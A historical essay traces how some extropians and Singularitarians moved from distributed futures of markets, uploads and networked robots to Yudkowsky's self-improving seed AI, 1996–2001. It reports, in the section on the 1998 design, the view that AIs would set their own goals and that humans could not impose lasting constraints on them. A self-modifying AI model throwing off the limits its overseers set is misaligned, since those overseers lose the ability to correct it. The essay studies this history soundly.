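# Why some extropians and singularitarians turned from distributed futures to seed AI, 1996–2001

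## The people, mailing lists and ideas involved

Extropianism was a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its members wanted to use science and technology to live far longer, think better and eventually become more than human. Many of them talked on the email list of the Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California, where they often discussed how an intelligence greater than human might first arise. In the mid-1990s they considered many answers: intelligent computers, networks that became intelligent, people with implants or better drugs, and human minds copied into machines. By 2001 a small group around Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's younger writers, had settled on one, an artificial intelligence that rewrites itself until it is far beyond human ability, which they called a seed AI. The group called themselves Singularitarians, meaning people who work to bring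 about the Singularity (the creation of superhuman intelligence) and don't just wait for it.

Unusually good documents survive on why they narrowed their hopes in this way, because the people involved did so much of their arguing in writing, but the record has gaps.

### The Extropians list

Max More, an English-born philosopher, founded the journal *Extropy* with a fellow graduate student who went by T. O. Morrow, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In 1990 they set up the Extropy Institute. The community was then growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, a later history of the group. The programmer Perry Metzger started the email list a year or two later and soon handed it over. A reporter for The Observer (1995), a British Sunday newspaper, met the extropians and found "computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists,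 and libertarians", most of them American.

Robin Hanson, later a well-known economist, was a health policy scholar at Berkeley in 1998. The Observer's *The Tomorrow People* (1995) ranked him as the movement's leading thinker, partly for his proposal of idea futures, markets in which people bet on disputed questions so that the price reflects their collective belief. Hal Finney was a programmer and cryptographer. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, was at the start of his career. Eugene Leitl wrote from Germany. Damien Sullivan liked to compare firms and markets with the superminds of science fiction, and thought that in one sense the Singularity had already happened. Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and self-taught, was a teenager when the list held its organised debate on the Singularity in 1998.

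More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) was the nearest thing these people had to a common creed. He posted version 2.6 to the list that July, for newer subscribers who might never have read it. It names five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. A spontaneous order is one that arises from many separate actions without anybody planning the result. More's chief example is the free market, but he also cites evolution, ecosystems, the brain and "agoric" computer systems, where programs compete for processing power in something like a market. He bases a politics on the idea, arguing that no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to run it, because prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect. This argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek. More sees society evolving towards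 "a polycentric system of distributed power shared among autonomous agents".

The *Principles* are just as sweeping about technology, and in them the extropians themselves become superhuman, by using drugs, computers and "soon neural-computer integration", and finally by merging with their machines. Artificial intelligence is one item in a long list of helpful technologies, somewhere between electronic communications and neuroscience. More gives the Singularity one sentence, which he presents as the opinion of "some of us". He describes it as a horizon past which nobody can foresee events, but doesn't say that a superhuman mind must cause it.

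The *Principles* are mostly about how people ought to live together, so a member could accept all of them and still forecast that a single AI would arrive before anything else did. Their distrust of central planners still fits poorly with the idea of one machine deciding everything, and this tension matters later.

More later removed Spontaneous Order from the principles, but not because he had turned towards seed AI. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, explained that few readers without a theoretical background understood the term, and that it seemed to commit extropians to liking every spontaneous order, whatever its results. He had been thinking of dropping it for over a year. When More (1998) announced the near-final text in *Extropian Principles 3.0* two years later, the replacement of Spontaneous Order by "Open Society" was still one of the changes since the previous draft.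 The new version, More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), is hardly friendlier to central design. It favours decentralising power and recommends trying many solutions at once, which More calls "social parallel processing". AI is tenth in a list of fifteen technologies. More kept the old sentence about accelerating progress but cut its second half, which was about a Singularity. So while a few members were moving towards seed AI, the movement's official statement changed, if anything, in the opposite direction.

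### Vinge's essay and the routes to superhuman intelligence

The list took its sense of "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He set out the idea in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

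Vinge argued that natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying things out in the world, while humans can run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such trials even faster would speed up progress by a comparable jump, and it could use that speed to design still better minds. Vinge credited the core of this argument to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines that design machines.

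He listed four ways it might begin:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, along with the people using them, may "wake up".
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge saw the existence of several routes as a further reason to be confident that at least one would work, though the first three all depend on continued improvement in computer hardware, so they are less independent than they look. The number of routes is less reassuring to someone who decides that only the first one matters.

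Vinge wrote that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project. He wanted more attention for intelligence amplification, or IA, by which he chiefly meant networks and interfaces. (The initials later stand for intelligence enhancement more generally, whether by drugs, surgery, implants or computer interfaces.) He thought IA was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and building on that ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. Some of his suggested projects were modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, or designing software that helps a committee stay focused. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might produce superhuman intelligence first.

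On surgical IA, Vinge thought that a direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second could help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. But the faster link would require surgeons to place a web of electrodes very precisely in tissue whose fine wiring they did not yet know. Anyone on the list who hoped for implants would have to wait for neurosurgery to improve a great deal.

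He had also hoped to show that IA was safer, but admitted that he couldn't. An enhanced person would still have the rivalrous instincts that humans evolved over millions of years, and one of his readers had pointed out that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". A mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. Although he was the best-known advocate of IA, he was conceding a good deal to people who would rather design a new mind than improve an existing one.

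Uploading, which is not on Vinge's list of four, was a favourite on the Extropians list. It means recording the structure of a particular person's brain in enough detail that a computer can reproduce its workings. If that succeeds, the program thinks and remembers as the person did, and its owner can copy it or run it faster. In September 1998, in an exchange with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge granted that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, but he thought that in its simplest form it gives only what he called weak superhumanity, a human mind at a higher clock speed. To illustrate the limit, his 1993 essay suggested that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight.

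Molecular nanotechnology means manufacturing with molecule-sized machines that put atoms or small groups of atoms exactly where the design requires. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), one of the ten books More told new extropians to read first. No one could do it in the 1990s. Anyone who learned how could make enormously powerful computers very cheaply, as well as weapons and instruments fine enough to scan a brain, so it comes up often in arguments about AI. Vinge, replying to Bostrom in 1998, agreed that nanotechnology alone would not bring the Singularity. He expected the design problems to grow until progress levelled off, unless there were better minds to do the designing.

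### Hanson's forum of 1998

Both of those remarks by Vinge come from a debate that Hanson organised, which gives the best single view of what a range of people on and around the list believed at one moment. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists all 34 people he invited to comment on Vinge's writings. Drexler, Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec were invited but sent nothing. Thirteen people sent comments: Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Finney and Leitl were also invited, and Finney joined in later.

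Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the Extropians list in August that each commentator had up to 1,500 words. Vinge then wrote replies. From 6 September, anyone could argue on the list for two weeks (Hanson gave the closing date variously as the 19th and the 20th). Vinge and the commentators received every message with "singularity" in the subject line, so that those who did not normally read the list could follow the discussion.

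Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has begun*, complained that conversations on the subject usually covered too much ground to make progress on any of it, so he tried to have everyone examine only Vinge's claims. This failed, and by 11 September he was observing that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, rejected the restriction, arguing that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, so they should discuss the event itself. In the same message he allowed that his own detailed account of a seed AI would be irrelevant if the Singularity came through neurological enhancement. Hanson conceded ("O.K. Uncle") after Vinge reduced his concept to two claims and left the rest open. The claims were that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress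 continues for some years, and that progress after it will be harder to understand.

The forum failed as a test of Vinge's theory. It is more useful than the debate Hanson had planned for finding out what different people expected, because nearly everyone argued for their own version of the Singularity. But it can't be treated as a poll, because Hanson, a sceptic about sudden change, drew up the invitations, and 21 of the 34 invitees sent no comment, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with their opinions.

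### What survives

The list's first five years are still not in the public archive. Members had treated the list as private, partly so that they could speak freely without their employers finding out. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told Leitl in August that no archive existed for those years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. When Yudkowsky learned of the gap in 1999, he was appalled and compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically everything since the list began and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

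The story therefore starts in 1996 partly because of which archives outsiders can read. Someone may have argued for a self-improving AI on the list in 1993 and been rebutted the next day, but an outsider can't check. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between the end of the old list's public mirror and the start of the later list's archive, as a reader points out in a comment on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. That gap matters less here because it seems to fall after 2001.

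The record is uneven even for the years that survive. Yudkowsky posted a great deal and also published long documents on the web setting out his plans from year to year, while most other members left replies in threads. His writings let us follow his own change of mind quite closely, but they are poor evidence of how many people changed with him. Readers he persuaded may have said nothing, and those who still expected the future to come through markets and implants had no particular reason to write a manifesto about it. He also wrote many of these documents to persuade, so the reasons he put first may not be the ones that changed his mind.

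The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the 1998 forum as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). The catalogue entry for the reprint listed eight of the thirteen commentators, leaving out Yudkowsky and Sullivan. Someone who knew the debate only from the book could easily miss that seed AI had an advocate in it.

Later recollections fill some gaps, but they are partisan. In the Roots of Progress newsletter, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute, evidently More, recalls that list members discussed many ideas in the early 1990s that now seem prophetic, which is plausible. He also states as fact that Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin, though the identity of its inventor is still disputed.

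## What a distributed future meant

Writers on superhuman intelligence in the 1990s used "distributed" to mean three different things. Power is distributed if many superhuman minds or organisations share the world and none of them can overrule the rest. Hardware is distributed if one mind runs on many machines at once. Development is distributed if many people share the work of building a mind. These meanings are easy to confuse, but someone who wanted to put an AI on the internet did not necessarily want a future with nobody in charge.

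Yudkowsky's claims in the 1998 debate show that many people could build an AI, or many machines could run it, without power being divided among several minds once the work was finished. He told Finney and colleagues that, given a computer as powerful as the human brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. With much less computing power it would probably take ten, but he thought a substantial fraction of the existing internet would be enough. An AI on the internet would be spread over thousands of machines but could still be one mind with one set of goals. The Manhattan Project version would need many contributors, but what they built could sit in a single room.

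The scenario that most excited Hanson was an economy of uploads, in which billions of minds may compete for work. Each mind can run on its own computer and is copied from a brain that no team designed.

The transhumanists' own glossary used "distributed" in its hardware sense. *Distributed Intelligence* (Kazlev 2001), adapted from an entry by Anders Sandberg, defined a distributed intelligence as one entity spread over a large volume with no distinct centre. Messages take longer to cross such a mind, but it is more flexible and can survive damage to its parts. "No distinct centre" describes the physical layout of the parts rather than a political arrangement, so such a mind can still have a single goal.

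### Chislenko's liquid intelligence

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, an insider among the extropians, had the fullest theory of a future spread over a network. In *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*, More (1998) announced that Chislenko was his first choice to take over the magazine More had edited for eight years. Sullivan used the phrase "liquid intelligence" in the 1998 debate and credited it to "Sasha" without defining it. *Networking in the Mind Age*, Chislenko's essay on a "superliquid economy", gives a fair idea of what he meant. Knowledge and skill would no longer belong to particular minds but would flow, as money does, to wherever they are useful.

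He was building on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had presented *The Age of Robots* (1994) at the Extropy Institute's first conference. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He expected faster computers to make reptile-like machines possible within the decade and, over the following half century, robots that learn like mammals. Moravec thought even immortal beings would have to compete. In *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) quoted with approval a passage in which Moravec warned that survivors must keep changing in directions they haven't chosen, because their competitors and predators keep growing.

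Chislenko accepted that such machines would overtake humans and replace them in most jobs, but he objected to picturing each one as a separate creature. A robot that slips on a banana peel a few times will learn to avoid banana peels, but from so little experience it may also draw conclusions no better than superstition. If it instead reports the fall to a nearby server, the server can combine the report with those of other robots, work out a general rule and send it back to all of them. Large stationary machines may also store and process information more efficiently than small mobile ones. Chislenko thought that sharing would make learning several orders of magnitude more efficient, and concluded that designers would have no real choice but to adopt it.

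He expected robots or their owners to buy and rent knowledge, and people to earn money by putting their machines in situations that produce useful new experience. Mark Miller and Drexler had proposed something similar for ordinary software in 1988, in the "agoric" systems that More listed among his spontaneous orders. Chislenko counted "computational economies", public key cryptography and computerised banking among the parts of his network that engineers had already designed or at least conceived.

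He said that property, privacy and security would split the network into compartments, and that the servers in them might hold conflicting opinions, so the result would not be "a gigantic superorganism". He thought this made the network safer, because a fault or hostile intrusion would stay in the compartment where it began.

Chislenko went further and called central control impossible, arguing that a system so large and so parallel has no centre. That doesn't seem to me to follow. Keeping archives in many places spreads out the hardware, but one owner with one purpose can run machines on every continent. Only the argument from property concerns who holds power, and it works only as long as owners can defend what they own. His forecast for the very long run leaves little room for separate owners, because he ends by imagining a single superintelligent entity that fills the universe.

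Chislenko also did not promise that individuals would survive. In *Drifting Identities*, a 1992 note, he had argued that a person who keeps growing may eventually reach a point where they are no longer the same person, and that this is hard to distinguish from dying. In the later essay, a human who wants to understand the networked minds must first change beyond recognition.

### Firms, markets and Metaman

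In September 1998 Sullivan argued that the world already had liquid intelligence. He began with Vinge's fiction, in which civilisations in a part of the galaxy called the High Beyond make things that people elsewhere can't copy even when they understand them. The inhabitants are much like anyone else, but physical conditions there allow faster links between people and computers, and so more complex organisations. Sullivan told Finney and colleagues that rich countries already have this kind of advantage over poor ones, because literacy, reliable contracts, general trust and a working price system let their citizens work together on projects that none of them could grasp alone.

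He compared the market to the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-changing minds that can form whatever structure a task requires and then dissolve again. Silicon Valley companies likewise rise, break up and recombine, and the effort to reach the Moon had formed out of the market and later dissolved back into it. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The head of a firm that makes such a product is only human, but his decisions draw on more thinking than any human could do alone and have effects on a similarly superhuman scale.

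If he was right, direct links between brains would transform what it is to be a person but have little effect on the economy. Training would cost less and colleagues might be more honest, but they would still cooperate by the same kind of process. The joint mind might not be sane either, since the parts of a single brain are already well connected and people still make slips and contradict themselves. Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only "a modest increase in GNP".

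Sullivan showed that superhuman results don't require a superhuman person. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superhuman ability would be entirely new, but it leaves open what would happen if somebody built a superhuman person. It is also a poorer guide to how fast things could change, because the people in a firm still think at human speed and no firm can redesign its engineers' brains.

A closely related idea comes from Gregory Stock's 1993 book *Metaman*, which describes humans and their machines as merging into a global superorganism. Cells that once lived alone became parts of bodies, which do things no cell can do, and Stock thought trade and technology were binding people together in a similar way. Hanson invited Stock to the 1998 debate, but Stock sent no comment. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, misremembered him as "Greg Stockman" but credited him with making the scenario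 much more plausible, probably with a very gentle takeoff. Sullivan's joke was at least sixteen years old, since Vinge also recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying he thought this scenario had happened centuries ago.

Metaman only partly fits the label "distributed." Nobody commands it, and the people in it still run their own lives, but Stock thought of it as a single organism, which Chislenko said his network would not be.

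### Hanson's economy of uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if AI researchers failed for a long time. He supposed that designing a mind from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever face. He had formed this impression over nine years of AI research, and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, people might own computers as powerful as the brain well before anyone knew how to program one to think.

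Copying a brain would take less understanding. Researchers would need a good model of its small units, such as cells or synapses, including how each changes in response to the others. Hanson likened uploading to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

Other people on the list also thought AI was a long way off. In November 1996 Yudkowsky proposed a standard letter to introduce outsiders to the Singularity, titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Finney (1996) replied in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, with almost no progress. He raised the worry that experiments might make conscious programs suffer, but wrote that existing AI was so primitive that this seemed "almost laughable".

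Finney was hardly more hopeful about the alternatives. He thought uploading would need breakthroughs in a very large number of fields. Molecular nanotechnology would need an assembler (a machine that places atoms), which he thought would be very hard to build without already having one. He still found Yudkowsky's outline plausible as a big picture. His post is good evidence that a well-informed member could think AI was far off, but it doesn't show that he had more faith in a distributed route.

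Hanson's economic argument assumes that AI fails. If machines can't replace human minds, human labour stays valuable, an upload can earn wages, and investors will pay to create uploads. Dan Clemmensen asked on the list why uploads should multiply faster than ordinary people. Hanson replied in *Re: The Poor Masses* (1996) that digital minds are presumably easy to copy. A copy can start work at once, without a childhood or an education.

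His example is an upload who practises contract law. She will agree to a copy if it can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy may even borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its wages. While contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, further copies are worth making, and each one adds to the competition. Wages soon fall close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. It makes little difference if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves, as long as a few agree and can't conspire to keep wages high. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of this one upload make up a large fraction of the profession.

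Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so he advised readers to own shares and property and depend less on their own earnings. He also expected the competition to change what people valued. Investors would prefer capable workers who valued life even when it was hard, so those workers would make the most copies and their outlook would spread. In the long run selection would favour whoever earned the best return on investments, including investments in new copies. Uploads who were too reckless or too shy about copying themselves would lose out.

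Many minds share power in this future, but not evenly. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, and some uploads might be "gods" in comparison with others. Hanson thought integration would keep the peace. He asked readers to imagine short people plotting to kill all the tall ones tonight. They don't do it, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because the killing might not stop with tall people. He therefore wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else, and added that a similar argument applied to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. The argument works for groups that need one another, but not for a newcomer powerful enough to manage without the others.

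Hanson was the best-known sceptic about explosive growth in the 1998 debate, but the future he described would arrive in "a sharp transition". He calculated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall might live about 260 times faster than an ordinary person. He also thought that delaying uploads would make the change more sudden, because the supporting technologies would be more mature by the time uploads arrived.

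### Vinge's ranking of September 1998

Vinge separated the speed of the change from the number of minds more clearly than anyone else in the debate. He distinguished between no Singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. In a hard takeoff, intelligence rises from roughly human to far superhuman in a very short time, such as days or weeks, while in a soft one this takes years or decades. He then ranked the outcomes he thought most likely, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. "Very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" was first. No Singularity was second, in a scenario where programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence enhancement and Metaman tied for third. He gave no probabilities, and said that betting at that stage was "really foolish".

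Vinge did not explain "fine-grained distribution" in that message, except to say that the evolution of such systems had impressed him a lot since his 1993 essay. Three days later he told Finney and colleagues that the processes inside the distributed systems of the day were unstable and changeable. He thought that if engineers scaled those systems up until some of the processes had human ability or greater, strange things would happen to the notion of a lasting self. Hanson (1998) noted in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge allowed for future self-aware modules not much larger than a human mind. Vinge seems to have had in mind a great many modest minds that combine and separate, with a total ability that rises very quickly.

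Someone could accept the whole case for a hard takeoff and still have no reason to expect a single AI. Vinge thought the AI route had a high possibility of a hard takeoff, but he didn't infer that one machine must be behind it. A single mind doesn't imply a hard takeoff either, since Chislenko's universe-filling mind evolves slowly.

In Vinge's favourite outcome, the hardware would certainly be distributed, and perhaps the selves would be too, but he did not forecast whether power would be shared. A swarm of processes might serve thousands of rival purposes or only one, and he said that his concept did not specify what the world would be like afterwards.

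### A shared doctrine or a mixture of views

In his 1996 post, Finney recalled that a group mind largely created the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He contrasted this with typical extropian ideas, which he described as more individualistic, picturing "augmented individuals rather than groups". Chislenko did not fit that description, but More put him in charge of the movement's magazine less than eighteen months after the post.

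Their forecasts also conflict on other points. Chislenko's and Moravec's depend on intelligent robots, whereas Hanson's upload era lasts only until somebody works out how to build a competitive AI or modify minds substantially. Sullivan thought the important change had mostly happened already. Hanson told ordinary people how they might get rich during the transition, while Chislenko doubted that much of human civilisation as he knew it would survive the twenty-first century.

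They did have markets in common. Chislenko's machines trade knowledge, Hanson's uploads bid down each other's wages, and Sullivan's superhuman beings are firms. These people had also been talking to one another for years. Hanson thanked Finney, Moravec, More and Vinge for comments on drafts of his essay, and Miller and Metzger for earlier discussions, many of them on the Extropians list. More had written a belief in spontaneous order into the movement's principles, and it probably made all of them quicker to see a large system as an economy, but it was no help in predicting whether uploads would come before AI.

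The movement had never required its members to choose between a distributed future and a single AI. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue of *Extropy*, in 1988, covered machine intelligence, intelligence augmentation, uploading and alternative social systems, among much else. Hanson's essay on uploads and Sullivan's post on firms don't use the word "distributed". Their views look like one position mainly to someone who has already settled on a single AI and groups all the alternatives together.

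The people who turned to seed AI did not all give up the same belief. Anyone who had agreed with Hanson would have to decide that programmers could build an AI before brain scanning made uploads possible. Someone who had followed Chislenko already expected machines to overtake people, and would only have to accept that a single machine could take charge.

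## What seed AI meant and how the plans narrowed from 1996 to 2001

In November 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the plan by which its parts work together. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology, with which it could make new hardware. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he specified that a seed AI would begin "dumber than human".

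The idea's obvious ancestor is the "ultraintelligent machine" that I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do with their mind. That includes designing machines, so it could design still better ones. Good therefore called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. But his machine is more intelligent than its makers from the start, so someone has to do the work of getting it to that level. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do much of that work too. His seed AI starts out less intelligent than its programmers, with just enough skill at programming to improve itself. This makes the project look cheaper, since people only have to build the beginning, but it depends on a bolder claim than Good's. It is much harder to believe that a machine could improve on human engineering when it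 is worse than most human engineers than when it is better than all of them.

A seed AI can rewrite the procedure by which it learns, while an ordinary learning program changes only what it knows. A neural network, for instance, adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers improve, but the procedure for adjusting them stays as the programmers wrote it. LessWrong's later entry *Seed AI* can therefore mislead when it compares the idea with Arthur Samuel's 1959 description of machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn without explicit programming. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, granted that people could train neural networks on many different problems, but he didn't think a standalone algorithm could substitute for a mind. He wanted to start with a primitive version of a whole mind, "complete but imbecilic", and use what little intelligence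 it had to help build the rest.

A seed AI also needs more than speed, as Vinge's fast-thinking dog suggests. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) distinguished computing power from efficiency, meaning how much intelligence a program gets out of its computer. Faster chips add only computing power, while a seed AI also becomes more efficient by using its intelligence to improve its code. Redesign can change how a mind thinks, too. His example was a blend of Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to put a queen on a certain square, blink out for a fraction of a second and have the results of a million moves. If the two halves worked together more closely, he might consciously consider only the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead.

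### The design of 1998

Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI came out of an argument with Max More. More had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but he doubted that it would go straight on to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky began listing the features of a seed AI that bear on the question, and at about three in the morning he realised that the list should be a separate document. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced it on 7 September 1998, the second day of Hanson's open debate. It was about half complete, and one of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". (A Power, in list slang borrowed from Vinge's fiction, is a mind vastly beyond human level.)

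The basic parts of the design are domain modules, which he shortened to "domdules". A full module can represent, notice, understand and invent things in its own domain. A chess module, for example, would represent the board and pieces in its data. Small pieces of code called codelets would notice simple facts about the position, such as that a bishop is attacking a rook. The module would understand the attack by connecting it to a purpose, such as winning the rook. It could invent by starting from a purpose and working out moves that achieve it.

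Matt Gingell, a reader on the list, skimmed the document in September 1999 and thought it differed little from classical AI, with its modules of specialised knowledge and a central world-model between them. Yudkowsky replied that the modules hold codelets rather than facts, and that the domains he meant were very general, such as causality and similarity, rather than cars or the French Revolution. The AI does have a world-model, he wrote, but it is not a single component. The term refers to the contents of all the modules and the connections between them, viewed together.

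The goal system gives the AI reasons to act. Yudkowsky had sketched one for the list in December 1996. Most goals exist only to serve other goals, so a sensible mind questions them. Someone crossing the room to fetch a tissue should stop if one is already within reach. Yudkowsky thought that a mind that kept asking what each goal was for would eventually look for one that needed no further justification. Until it found one, its interim goal would be to keep looking.

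The 1998 document has a section on "interim goal systems", and another rejects Asimov laws, the fixed rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. That December, Billy Brown wrote on the list that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex self-modifying system, and Yudkowsky (1998) greeted him as the first sane person he had found. Under this plan, people would write the first version of the AI, but the AI would work out what was worth doing. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value, at which point its interim goals would collapse and it would stop acting.

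The AI most needs to understand source code, including its own. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters who paint a picture pixel by pixel, because the brain has a visual cortex but nothing similar for code. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program as directly as people perceive shapes. In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan asked what environment Yudkowsky would give his AI, and suggested a simple simulated space or full three-dimensional vision. Yudkowsky answered that AIs were already native to code, an environment richer than any human had ever seen.

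The AI would need to understand its own architecture to write new abilities for itself or design better AIs. Until then, it could only make its existing parts run better. Yudkowsky expected gaining this understanding to be the main obstacle and, as "just a guess", the last one. His design doesn't show how to get past it, as Gingell had noticed. Gingell wrote that anyone who had written a program that could improve itself in a new and open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky answered "Precisely", and called this the entire problem of seed AI. He had listed in some detail the parts that a self-improving mind would need, but he had no program. In 2000 he still described Chrystalyn, a much simplified version, as "simply an idea".

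### Eurisko as a precedent

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, wrote the program in the early 1980s. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could also modify them. Yudkowsky thought a promising AI was one that had done at least one thing no human had done, and that Eurisko had managed this in several fields. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later web post, repeats reports that the program became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits.

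Eurisko was not a seed AI by his own definition of November 1999, though, because it couldn't redesign its architecture. It could improve its own rules but couldn't program new domains for itself. In *Singularity Analysis* he had called this its great acknowledged weakness, and he took it as a precedent for the obstacle he expected a seed AI to meet. If the reports are right, Eurisko shows that a program can take the first steps in self-improvement, but it doesn't show what happens once a program understands its whole design.

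Even the first steps were hard to verify. Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that Lenat's results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated". Lenat had not released the source code, despite requests, and according to the post that proposes to rebuild the program, his introductory paper leaves a programmer mystified about how the program works. Hardly anybody had reused the self-modifying heuristics, apparently not even Lenat in his next project, Cyc. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because outsiders couldn't see the code and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. But the heuristics may also have been less general than he hoped, and programmers who had only the papers could not test this.

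### From many AIs to one, 1996–1998

Two years before Yudkowsky published the design, his idea of the Singularity didn't depend on any particular machine. On 18 November 1996, he announced two web pages in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He wrote *Staring into the Singularity* to convince readers that they could not comprehend smarter-than-human beings but should still reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He described the other page as a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with current technology. He was therefore promoting both IA and machine intelligence in the same message.

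Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) summarised the essay for a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. He told the man that computers would one day match human researchers, and that computing power would go to infinity three years afterwards, in about 2025. In this account, the computers are a workforce that speeds up computer research by doing it faster than people can. No single computer matters more than the rest, and none has to rewrite its own mind. Nobody needs to start a special project to build them, because the computer industry is already making faster computers every year.

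Yudkowsky didn't take this very literally even then. In the same letter he called his arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish don't keep doubling until they outweigh the world, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

These messages are a safer guide to his views in 1996 than the essay, because he kept revising it. The copy that readers now tend to cite, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dates from May 2001. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post, quotes a later text in which the doubling time had changed from eighteen months to two years and the predicted date from 2025 to 2021. That text still had more than one AI doing the research. The quoted passage also includes Yudkowsky's remark that he would personally like to do it sooner. This sounds more like him in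 2001, when he was making plans, than in 1996, when he was making forecasts, though he may have written it at any time between.

By the end of 1996, Yudkowsky had begun to think about how a superhuman mind might work inside. In the December post that sketched a goal system, he quoted the essay's idea of a "Perceptual Transcend". Humans build a complicated idea out of simpler ones and need some effort to hold the pieces together. After a Perceptual Transcend, a mind would take in the whole idea at once, as people see a picture, and would use such ideas as the simple pieces of still larger ones. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, but he called it a model of "*a* (not the) Singularity" and said he had invented it in about thirty seconds. He was showing that a designed mind could be incomprehensible to humans, and he didn't yet have a plan to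 design one.

He had made that change by September 1998. Hanson had quoted the 1996 essay during the debate, and Yudkowsky replied on 18 September that the passage was only ever an introduction to explosive growth. He wrote that it wasn't plausible as a scenario because it assumed that all the AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time, and it left out increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. He also gave a new reason for believing in the Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He added that he might not be the only person who could. In the same message, he estimated that he could do it in five years with a Manhattan Project.

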